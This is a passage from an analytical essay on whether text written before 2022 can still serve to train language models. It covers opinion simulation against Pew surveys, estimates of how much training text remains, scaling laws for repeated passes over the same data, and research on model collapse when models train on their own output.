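The Baltimore results support a fair defense of old text, which is that most opinions change slowly. Repeating the 2025 answers would have predicted the 2026 answers to the same questions very well. A newer model given 258 answers per person did much worse on the questions whose answers it had to infer. When someone has already asked a question, the old survey answers may be more useful than a new model's simulation.

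That defence fails for questions nobody had yet thought to ask. Americans had no views in 2022 about the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and few would have had any about face coverings for immigration officers. Such questions are common. More than half of the questions in Pew's test had never appeared in its surveys. The share is presumably lower among the questions people ask chatbots, because pollsters follow the news, though chatbot users follow it too.

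The simulation's average error was about 12 points for old and new questions alike. For an old question, though, a developer can look up an earlier result. For a new one, the model has to infer opinion from what it learned about each group, and it tends to infer too much from this. In the Iran questions, 94 percent of simulated Democrats expected the conflict to leave the Iranian people worse off, compared with 56 percent of real ones. Opus and GPT-4.1 both learned from text written well after 2022. A model trained only on text from before December 2022 would presumably have even less relevant information.

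### Giving the model a recent survey

Retrieval solves the simplest part of the problem. If software puts Pew's latest figures in the prompt, a model trained on a frozen corpus can report that 52 percent of adults are more concerned than excited about AI. This requires only a few numbers, which a survey of a few thousand people can supply if they answer it themselves rather than using chatbots.

Recent answers help much less when the model must extend them to something else. Pew's average error was 12 points even with 71 items from 2025. When Bafna and colleagues' prompts happened to contain a person's 2025 answer to an identical question, the model repeated that answer every time. This worked because the real answers had barely changed, but it would have missed any change. Adding recent news does not reliably fix this either. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*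 reports that feeding live news to simulated respondents did not improve their accuracy. Increasing their number from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample from the same model has the same bias. Verasight runs surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Pew's results are consistent with it.

A percentage also leaves out people's reasons. Pew found that 73 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier. Its figures don't show which jobs these adults have in mind, what they have seen at work, or what would reassure them. A model that has to explain or answer their worries needs to learn from what they have said in their own words, most of it since 2022.

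## The size of the reserve against the demand for data

Text from 2019 may teach algebra or English grammar as well as text from 2026 does, but a developer needs a great deal of it. A corpus frozen in November 2022 keeps the stock of human writing that existed then but adds nothing people have written since. How long that stock lasts depends on how much of it people have saved, how many times a model can usefully train on it, and how fast demand grows.

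### An estimate from 2024

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), the source of the best-known estimate, puts the effective stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80 percent chance that developers will first use all of this stock between 2026 and 2032.

The calculation is in the full paper of the same name, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first published in 2022 and later revised. They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, that an average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up about 4 bytes. Together, these figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

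They then adjusted the estimate for quality and repetition, which is why they call the result "effective". Much of the web is junk, so they assumed that developers could use only 10 to 40 percent of it. But developers can also train on the same text several times, which raised the estimate by a factor of two to five. An effective stock of 300 trillion tokens therefore represents roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text. Because the 300 trillion already includes repetition, multiplying it by four passes would count the repetition twice.

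Most of this text already existed in 2022. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the web's text grows by 0 to 10 percent a year, so two years of growth would account for at most about 17 percent of the 2024 total, leaving 250 to 300 trillion effective tokens from before then. Recent years make up a somewhat larger share of their separate estimate of everything people upload, including posts behind a login. They estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024 and that the accumulated total is 3,100 trillion, so two years at that rate would make up between an eighth and a third of the total.

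However, a frozen corpus can include only the web pages that archives captured in time. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens by the same estimate. If 10 to 40 percent of that is usable, and up to 17 percent came after 2022, the public reserve contains roughly 11 to 52 trillion distinct tokens. By 2023, one team had filtered 5 trillion good tokens out of Common Crawl.

Private reserves may well be larger. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) notes that Common Crawl misses PDF files, pages behind a login, and pages that a site assembles only when someone visits. Google surely has a more complete collection, and OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. This supports Burden and colleagues' case for wider access, since a newcomer can no longer crawl the web as it was in 2021.

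### What developers use

Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the 2024 forecast, also keeps a list of training sets. The list runs to August 2025 and shows language datasets growing 3.7-fold a year. The table combines entries from that list with three reports from developers and the press. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the exact figure for that model, DeepSeek gives the figure for DeepSeek-V4, and Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reports that Z.ai expanded its training data from 23 to 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5.

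| Model | Released | Training tokens, in trillions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | more than 32 |

Disclosed training sets are growing much more slowly than before. Villalobos and colleagues measured growth of about 2.4-fold a year up to 2024. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have grown to about 86 trillion by April 2026, but the highest figure in the table is still Qwen3's 36 trillion. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that seems to be calculated from the model's estimated computation, since the smaller model released with it has 23 trillion. Developers of many of the strongest models do not publish the size of their training sets, so growth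 may have continued undisclosed.

The public evidence suggests that the forecast has so far been too pessimistic. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could use up the stock as early as 2025 if they trained relatively small models on far more text than the most efficient use of computing power requires. Every training set disclosed so far has been less than an eighth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. The 2022 version of the forecast expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. The later version moved the date to 2028, mainly because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can be as good as books and papers, and that models can learn from the same text more than once.

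### Training on the same text again

Developers of large language models used to make only one pass, or epoch, over the training text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested whether repeated passes could substitute for new data. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, which is itself pre-LLM text. When they trained the largest model on 44 billion distinct tokens four times over, its loss on unseen text was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion.

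They summarised the results in a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The constant R* sets how fast repeated text loses value. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to their runs and got about 15, which makes each repetition worth about 6 percent less than the one before. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches U × (1 + R*), or about 16 times the distinct text.

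The table applies the formula to a reserve of 10 trillion tokens, near the bottom of the range for Common Crawl.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Value of the last pass compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 105 trillion | 38% |
| 60 | 600 trillion | 157 trillion | 2% |

Four passes over 10 trillion tokens of old text would match the size of the largest disclosed training set of 2025. Lack of quantity is therefore a weak objection to a frozen corpus at the sizes developers have reported. But going from 16 passes to 60 nearly quadruples the computation and raises the value of the text by only half, so repetition cannot meet a demand that keeps rising.

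### What later experiments changed

In the formula, more repetition always helps, if only slightly, which makes it less accurate for the larger numbers of passes. In practice, a model eventually memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text, which researchers call overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including models trained for 44 passes, and their formula underestimates the loss of those models.

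Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text. They found that tokens in a second pass were worth 87 to 102 percent of fresh ones, which agrees well with the earlier result. After that, the value fell much faster than the 2023 formula predicts. The average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after about four to ten passes, depending on how much training each parameter received, whereas the formula predicts about 25 passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a matching single-pass run ended with a higher loss than one pass over the same text. Stopping those runs early would have produced better models.

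The best number of passes over a fixed corpus also fell as models grew. On 1 billion distinct tokens, it was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and 4 for one with 2 billion. As developers keep building larger models, they can therefore usefully repeat a frozen corpus fewer times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the usual formula for loss and reaches a similar result. Each additional pass does more damage than the last, and the damage grows more than proportionally with the number of parameters per distinct token.

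Chai and Xiong's own formula allows a rough comparison between the cost of repetition and the cost of age. They found that repetition raises loss, relative to the same amount of fresh text, by

ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) × N / U

In their notation, R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U again the number of distinct tokens. A model with a trillion parameters and a reserve of 10 trillion tokens has z = 0.3 after four passes. At about 4 bytes per token, repetition then adds about 0.016 nats of loss per token. Sixteen passes would add about 0.09 nats and sixty about 0.38. Based on Li and colleagues' measurements, age adds about 0.13 nats on general web pages for a typical gap of four or five years. A developer who trains four times on old text would therefore lose about eight times as much from its age as from the repetition. At sixty passes, repetition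 would add about three times as much loss as age.

The comparison is only a guide to orders of magnitude. Chai and Xiong fitted the formula to models with at most 361 million parameters, so applying it to a trillion parameters means extrapolating nearly 3,000-fold. Many of today's largest models also use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and they may tolerate repeated data differently.

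### Getting more out of each token

Better training methods can delay overfitting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. They used much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation by shrinking a model's parameters slightly at every training step. For their largest models, the best value was more than 30 times the usual one. With this change, models kept improving as their size increased, even at sizes where the standard method had made them worse.

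They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Even three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the limit they calculated for a single model of any size. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these techniques. This figure compares the limits of fitted curves as the size and number of models go to infinity, so no actual model reached it. In practice, though, a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

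A test closer to ordinary use involved further training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model trained the usual way on the full 73 billion. This is encouraging for subjects like mathematics, where old text is still mostly correct.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage together with a copy that had a random share of its tokens hidden. This makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised wording. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. They measured this gain for single models with strong weight decay, so one cannot simply multiply it by the 5.17 from Kim's experiments. They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, in line with Chai and Xiong's result.

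*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports the largest number of useful passes. Min found that smaller batches than usual work better when the text repeats, probably because the parameter updates a model makes after each batch are noisier. Cutting documents up and joining them differently on every pass also helped. With these and other changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 32 passes over 1 billion tokens, and a model a tenth that size kept improving for 240.

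Small batches require many updates in sequence, which extra computers can only partly speed up. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion distinct tokens could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best result. A developer could finish sooner by using larger batches and accepting a smaller gain. For a reserve of this size, training time may limit rereading as much as the text itself does.

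All these experiments are far smaller than commercial training runs. Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens are one 180,000th of Qwen3's 36 trillion, and Min's 1 billion are one 36,000th. Even the 178 billion distinct tokens in the 2023 experiments are only about one 200th. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves predict that the savings in data persist with more text, but nobody can tell from 200 million tokens whether the factor at 10 trillion is five or two. The value of the first few passes over the same text is much better established, because several groups have measured it with different models and data.

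### How a closed reserve can still grow

The people maintaining a frozen corpus may add old writing that nobody has yet digitised or shared. Levine and colleagues, who trained talkie, expect eventually to gather more than a trillion tokens of historical text. That would nominally add a tenth to a 10-trillion-token reserve. Judging by their tests of error-filled scans, though, a trillion scanned tokens may be only as useful as 300 to 700 billion clean ones. Better transcription of scans already in the reserve could help as much as finding new books.

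Private archives are far larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging services each hold on the order of a thousand trillion tokens. The services' records would usually show when someone sent a message, so much of this text could qualify as pre-LLM. But people wrote it without expecting it to train a model, competing companies hold it, and it is probably lower in quality than web pages. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that anyone could combine it for a single training run, and they calculate that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

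Other languages add to the total, but unevenly. English web pages are of limited help to a developer who wants a good model of Basque. Muennighoff and colleagues report that filtering one web collection for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian leaves on the order of 100 million tokens. By their formula, repeating this text could never make it worth more than 1.6 billion fresh tokens. Even Chinese is scarce relative to its number of speakers. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that it accounts for 1.3 percent of web content and that Beijing has a plan for 2028 to build national datasets for AI. If 1.3 percent of the web's text is Chinese, the indexed web holds between 0.7 and 2.7 trillion usable tokens of it. A frozen corpus is more restrictive in these languages than in English, and much of the old web text in the smaller ones is machine translation.

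Computer code can make up some of the difference. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python into English training text doubled the effective number of tokens, even on tests that involved only natural language. Much public code from before 2022 survives, including the copies in the Arctic Code Vault.

### Rewriting old text

A developer can also stretch the reserve by having a model rewrite it. The model might turn one encyclopedia article into many versions, such as a dialogue, a set of questions and answers, or a simpler explanation, and the developer then trains on these alongside the original. The new wording should make it harder for the trained model to memorise particular sentences.

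The rewritten text is machine text, though, so a reserve that includes it is no longer a human one. A rewriter trained on the web of 2026 can also bring in whatever the freeze was meant to keep out. Levine and colleagues found that even AI transcription can do this, and rewriting allows far more changes. A rewriter may add a later discovery, correct an error that historians would want to keep, or replace unusual phrasing with a chatbot's style.

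A rewriter trained only on the reserve avoids this, since it has no later facts or chatbot prose to add. There is some evidence that a model can benefit from the output of another model trained on the same text. When Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model to imitate an earlier one of the same design, the new model had a lower loss than the earlier one. The rewriter may still leave out rare details, like the red hats in Burden and colleagues' example, but keeping every original in the training set limits the damage.

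A developer could vary the human text without changing its words before having a model rewrite anything. Min did this by rearranging documents, and Xu by hiding tokens. Chai and Xiong also tried splitting words into different tokens on each pass, which helped only when they repeated the text many times. These methods yield smaller gains than unlimited paraphrases might, but they don't add machine-written text to the corpus.

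No form of rewriting adds knowledge that neither the text nor the rewriter had. Ten faithful rewrites of Wikipedia as it stood in August 2022 would all name Elizabeth II as the British monarch, although she died that September.

### Whether demand has to keep growing

The forecast of a shortage depends on the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training computation is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so under this rule four times the computation requires twice the text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold a year. If that continued and developers followed the rule, their demand for text would double every year.

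At that pace, doubling the reserve makes it last one more year. Compared with a single pass, four passes add a little under two years, and sixteen add about three and a half by the formula of 2023, though probably less by the later measurements. If human text grows by 10 percent a year, the top of Villalobos and colleagues' range, adding the text of 2023 to 2026 would make the stock 46 percent larger, which would cover about half a year's growth in demand. Lifting the freeze would therefore matter for the content of the added text, but hardly at all for its volume.

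Developers may not follow the rule, and the sizes they disclose suggest that some have used computing power in other ways. They can enlarge a model without adding training text, though the larger model is more expensive to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this approach could match the gains from up to a hundredfold increase in computation before the improvement levelled off.

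Reinforcement learning requires different material from the developer, namely tasks and a reliable way of scoring attempts at them. The model generates the attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Villalobos and colleagues pointed to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned from machine-generated geometry problems. They considered it less clear whether the approach would extend to language tasks, where answers are harder to check.

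So far these methods have come on top of large-scale pretraining. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V4 after pretraining it on more than 32 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2* describes reinforcement learning after pretraining on 15.5 trillion. Later stages can also reuse a small amount of text. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on worked examples of reasoning. With the same number of training updates, the model reasoned better and forgot less of what it already knew after many passes over 200 examples than after one pass over a larger set. The model was already pretrained, so the result doesn't show how much text pretraining needs.

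Synthetic data has a mixed record in pretraining. Models can produce it in large volumes, and OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested artificial material that contains no human language, such as long strings of nested brackets and the changing patterns of a simulated grid. The idea is that a model might learn general skills from this material, such as keeping track of structure, before it sees any real text. When real text was limited to 100 million tokens and total computation was fixed, repeated passes over the real text alone gave a lower loss than using part of the computation on any of the artificial material.

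Extra computation on the artificial material helped when Stern and colleagues added it to 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. Such material can hardly extend a reserve thousands of times larger. The experiment is not evidence against synthetic prose or checked solutions to mathematical problems, which resemble what the model will later have to write.

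### A whole diet or a small reference set

Most of these difficulties arise because the reserve has to supply everything a model learns in pretraining. A frozen corpus can also serve as a fixed sample of human writing against which researchers compare newer text and models, and for that purpose it can be very small. Min measured loss on 100 million tokens of unseen text, and reports that Xu's group used 10 million and Kim's 4 million. The largest of these samples is a hundred-thousandth the size of a 10-trillion-token reserve.

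The sample size needed depends on how rare the feature is. In a random sample of 100 million words, a word that occurs once per million words should appear about 100 times, give or take 20 by chance. The real margin is somewhat wider because words tend to recur within a document. Such a sample would easily reveal a tenfold rise in "delve". A word a hundred times rarer would appear about once, so measuring its frequency to the same precision would take 10 billion words, which is still a small fraction of the reserve.

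Stricter checks are also more practical on a small set. Its curators can accept only pages captured well before GPT-3, exclude sentences that look like machine translation, and have people examine samples. They can choose documents to cover many languages and kinds of writing instead of accepting whatever a crawler collected. They also have to keep the set out of training data, because a model that has memorised the reference text will score too well on it.

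Age matters less when old text serves only as a reference set, but the set can still mislead. If a developer selects new web pages by how closely they resemble a sample from 2021, the filter will reject some chatbot prose, but also human writing about new subjects in new words. A reference set is therefore safer for measuring change than for judging quality. A developer who trains on a mix of old text and machine-written text needs more old text than a reference set but less than a full training set. The amount depends on the share of human text needed to prevent model collapse.

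## Old and fresh human data in repeated training on model output

The second premise in the argument for relying on old text is that training on machine-written text harms later models. It can, and researchers have measured the decline in models trained over repeated rounds on their own output. They have also found that mixing human data into each round slows or stops the decline. Anyone with a frozen corpus needs to know whether old human data has the same effect.

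### How repeated fitting loses variety

Suppose adult heights in a country follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm (a variance of 100). A researcher measures ten people and fits a bell curve using their mean and variance. The researcher then draws ten simulated heights from that curve, fits a new curve to those, and keeps repeating the process without measuring another real person.

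Ten heights vary less around their own mean than around the true one, by a tenth on average. The average variance after t fits is therefore

100 × 0.9^t

After 20 fits, the variance is about 12, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.5 cm. The mean also drifts, because every sample is a little off and nothing in later rounds corrects the error. After 20 fits, it is typically about 9 cm away from 170 cm. If the process continues, the curve narrows to a single height determined by chance. Larger samples greatly delay this. With 1,000 heights in each round, the variance takes nearly 700 rounds to halve.

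Statisticians usually correct for the shrinkage by dividing by nine instead of ten. This keeps the average variance across runs at 100, but only because the variance grows enormously in a few of them. In a typical run, it still falls by about 11 percent a round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) and *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) both proved that the variance goes to zero even with the correction.

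The red hats in Burden and colleagues' example disappear in the same way, and once a sample contains none, they cannot return. Eventually everyone wears the same colour, and the chance that it is red equals red's original share, one in a hundred.

### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov's group made the idea widely known with a paper in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on the test set from 115 to 34. They then divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

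When none of the original text was kept, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, the models got only slightly worse. These models also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the kept text may not explain the whole difference. In one example, the prompt was a passage about medieval church towers, and by the ninth generation the model's continuation had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

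Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search discards rare wordings in every round, so it probably sped up the decline. Alemohammad and colleagues call any preference for typical output "sampling bias". In their experiments with image models, it preserved the quality of individual pictures but made their variety shrink faster. Commercial chatbots also have some of this bias, since their developers train them to give answers that people rate highly.

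Later work on larger models found losses in a similar order. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten generations with two models of 7 billion parameters, each time fine-tuning the same base model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. Rare forms disappeared first, and irregular forms gave way to regular ones. A measure of how consistently the models expressed similar meanings in similar sentence structures rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It held up when a larger model scored the passages and kept only the best 70 percent, but not when the researchers kept a random 70 percent. Selecting the best passages can therefore prevent some of the damage without new human text, at least over ten generations.

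In the *Nature* experiment, keeping a tenth of the original text protected the models. That text was old, so the result supports keeping a frozen corpus. But the test text came from the same collection, so a model that had learned nothing since the first round would have passed.

### Fixed, fresh and accumulated data

Alemohammad and colleagues compared three versions of the loop, mostly with models that generate faces or handwritten digits. In the first, each model trained only on earlier models' output, and quality and variety both fell within five generations unless the researchers biased the sampling. In the second, they added the same set of real images to every round. This slowed the decline, but they concluded that a fixed set of real data can only delay it.

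The third version added new real images every round. With enough of them, the models stopped getting worse, and their quality settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on the sampling bias. The first model did not affect that level. In a test with bell curves, each round used 100 new real samples and 900 synthetic ones, and the error settled at the same value whether the first model had learned from 100 real samples or 1,000. A modest amount of synthetic data helped, because it carried information from real samples in earlier rounds.

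Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tried a fourth version, in which each new model trains on the original data and the output of all earlier rounds. They pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of short children's stories. When new output replaced the old data, the loss on test stories rose with every round. When the data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell, although the only data added after the first round was the models' own output.

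They explained the difference with a simpler model, in which each round fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E is the error of a model trained on the original data alone, the error after n rounds is

replacing: E × n

accumulating: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original if each round's data replaces the last, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original, because the batch from round n makes up only 1/n of the data and so its contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/n².

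This is encouraging for a frozen corpus, because the loop gets no real data beyond the original, which is only a tenth of the accumulated data after ten rounds. However, the stories that served as real data were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that a loop can stay close to its starting text, whoever wrote it. Training on all the data also takes more compute each round. A developer with a limited budget would train on a sample of it, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that models trained on samples of a fixed size can still get worse.

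### What counts as collapse

The second and fourth versions of the loop are more alike than the conclusions drawn from them suggest. In their experiment with faces, Alemohammad and colleagues also kept the synthetic images from earlier rounds alongside the fixed set of real ones. By the fifth round, the distance between generated and real images had about doubled, and then it levelled off. They took this as evidence of collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and took the levelling off as evidence that the models had avoided it.

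Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace this dispute to definitions. They found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. Alemohammad's group counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's group required the error to grow without limit. Other papers use the term for the loss of rare content, the shrinking of variety to nothing, or the appearance of output unlike anything in the real data. Even the *Nature* paper uses more than one meaning. It defines collapse by the loss of rare content and convergence to a narrow distribution, but in its theorem about bell curves, the error grows without limit because the mean drifts away from its original value.

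Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models trained on accumulating data will not become useless but will lose some rare content, though nobody knows how much. Schaeffer also helped write the accumulation paper, so this is partly a defence of earlier work, but it rests on the sensible point that people don't delete the data already on the internet after training a model. They add that one possible precaution is to set aside human data now, and that the leading developers need do nothing further because they have already collected it.

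Their estimate of how long total collapse would take deserves more caution, because rare items disappear much sooner. In the simplest model, each round copies the frequencies in a random sample from the previous round, and the number of rounds before total collapse grows with the size of the sample. They calculate that with a quadrillion tokens, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. But an item that occurs only once in the data has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next round, however large the sample.

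Machine text can also do harm in a single round. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on five mixtures of human and synthetic text, then tested them on many kinds of writing, including scientific papers, books and emails. On one group of tests, average perplexity rose from 21 to 22, 23, 28 and 52 as the share of synthetic text increased, so most of the increase came at the last step. The tests consist of human text, which somewhat favours models trained on more of it. Still, the second premise seems to hold strongly when the training data is almost entirely model output, and only weakly when it includes a good share of human writing.

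### One real data point

In May 2026, news outlets reported a much stronger result, that a single piece of human data could prevent collapse. The paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters* on 14 May. Its preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. In each round, the researchers draw M samples from the current model, add m samples from an outside source, and fit the next model to all of them. The model collapses when m is zero but need not when m is one, even if M is enormous.

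The single outside point has to be added in every round, a requirement most summaries leave out. It doesn't have to be new, and in one simulation it always had the same value.

Avoiding collapse in this sense is also a long way from being right. Jangjoo and colleagues show that the model's parameters, θ, never settle on one value. They keep wandering, and over many rounds the time they spend near each value is proportional to

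e^(−2m × D(θ))

Here D(θ) measures how far the model with parameters θ is from the outside source. The formula does not contain M, so adding more model output does not make the result worse, but the pull towards the truth is weak when m is small.

Suppose the model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads, and each round includes one real toss. By the formula, the estimate is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. It never gets stuck at either end, so it has not collapsed, but it is useless. With 100 real tosses in every round, the estimate usually stays within 3 or 4 percentage points of the truth. In the red hats example, with one real person per round, the model's share of red hats averages the correct 1 percent over the long run. But the share is below 0.1 percent almost nine tenths of the time, and short bursts with far too many red hats bring the average up.

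The researchers point out that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and may behave differently. In Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, Roudi said the next step is to test the principle on larger models. The researchers also found that repeated training on model output can sometimes avoid collapse without outside data if the fitting method favours certain parameter values from the start.

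Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, obtained a more useful guarantee by letting data accumulate. Each round adds a batch that mixes new real samples with model output, and the fitting procedure does not distinguish between them. They proved that, for a bell curve, the model converges to the true distribution with any fixed share of real data above zero, and even with a share that shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

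Learning can take a very long time when most of each batch is synthetic. If less than half is synthetic, the model learns at the best possible rate, and halving the squared error of the mean takes twice as many rounds. At 90 percent synthetic, the same improvement takes about 32 times as many. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that more human data is needed than earlier theory implied, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the safe limit on synthetic data varies with the task. No one can yet tell developers what percentage of synthetic data will work for a large language model.

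### What "fresh" means in these experiments

Nearly all of this research assumes that the real world stays the same. Shumailov's group wrote that collapse occurs "even in the absence of a shift" in the data, but did not test what happens when the data shifts. Turgeman and Tirer draw all their real samples from the same bell curve. *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of models that learn from their own answers, explicitly assumes that the questions users ask do not change over time.

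In such a world, "fresh" data is data that no earlier model has trained on. It can be any age, and it is valuable because its chance errors are independent of those in the first sample. The owner of a frozen corpus could supply fresh data by dividing the corpus into parts and opening a new one for each generation of models. Every part would count as fresh in Alemohammad's sense, even though none would contain text from after November 2022. The supply would run out with the final part, and early models would have less human text to train on.

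The experiments therefore support using old human text to protect against collapse. They can't show whether it keeps a model up to date, because the world in the experiments never changes.

### A loop in a changing world

A short calculation shows what may happen when the world does change. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose that the model learns a single average, such as the percentage of people who hold some opinion. In each round, a share a of its training data is old text with the average μ_old, a share b is fresh text with the average μ_now, and the rest is its own output from the round before. If m is the model's average in one round, the average in the next is

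m_next = a × μ_old + b × μ_now + (1 − a − b) × m

The model settles when m_next equals m. Moving the terms in m to one side gives (a + b) × m = a × μ_old + b × μ_now, and so

m = (a × μ_old + b × μ_now) / (a + b)

The point where the model settles depends only on the balance between old and fresh text. The amount of model output affects how quickly the model settles, because the remaining distance is multiplied by 1 − a − b in each round.

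For μ_old and μ_now, we can use Pew's figures for the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI, which was 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2026. The table rests on the generous assumption that each kind of text accurately reflects the opinions of its time.

| Old text | Fresh text | Model output | The model settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 90% | 38% |
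| 10% | 5% | 85% | 42.7% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 42.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 85% | 47.3% |
| none | 10% | 90% | 52% |

With no fresh text, the model is perfectly stable and continues to reflect 2022. It would count as healthy under every definition in the collapse literature because it matches the original data. The second and third rows settle at the same value, although one contains more than twice as much model output. The distance to that value halves in a little over four rounds in the second row and in less than one in the third.

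If opinion keeps moving, old text makes the model fall further behind in every round. In the long run, the model's average moves at only b/(a + b) times the speed of the real one, which is a third of the speed with 10 percent old text (a) and 5 percent fresh text (b). With no old text, the model keeps pace but trails by a constant distance, equal to the change per round divided by b. If opinion shifts by one point a round and 5 percent of the text is fresh, the model trails by 20 points. A single fresh data point among billions would prevent collapse in Roudi's sense but leave the model far behind current opinion.

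Published theory supports parts of this. According to *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025), a loop with a steady supply of real data settles into a pattern centred on the source of that data, though the paper's source never changes. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) allows for change. It considers models whose predictions influence the data they later train on, and proves that, as long as this influence is not too strong, the effect of the starting model fades geometrically even if the environment never settles. Neither paper tests language models, and nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of repeating the *Nature* study with text that changes from one generation to the next.

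A language model can also do more than average its training data. It can learn that the figure was 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2026, and give the right one for either year. That requires text that makes its date clear, and few web pages carry a date stamp. The calculation fits best where the text gives no sign of its age, as with the frequency of a word or an attitude the writer takes for granted.

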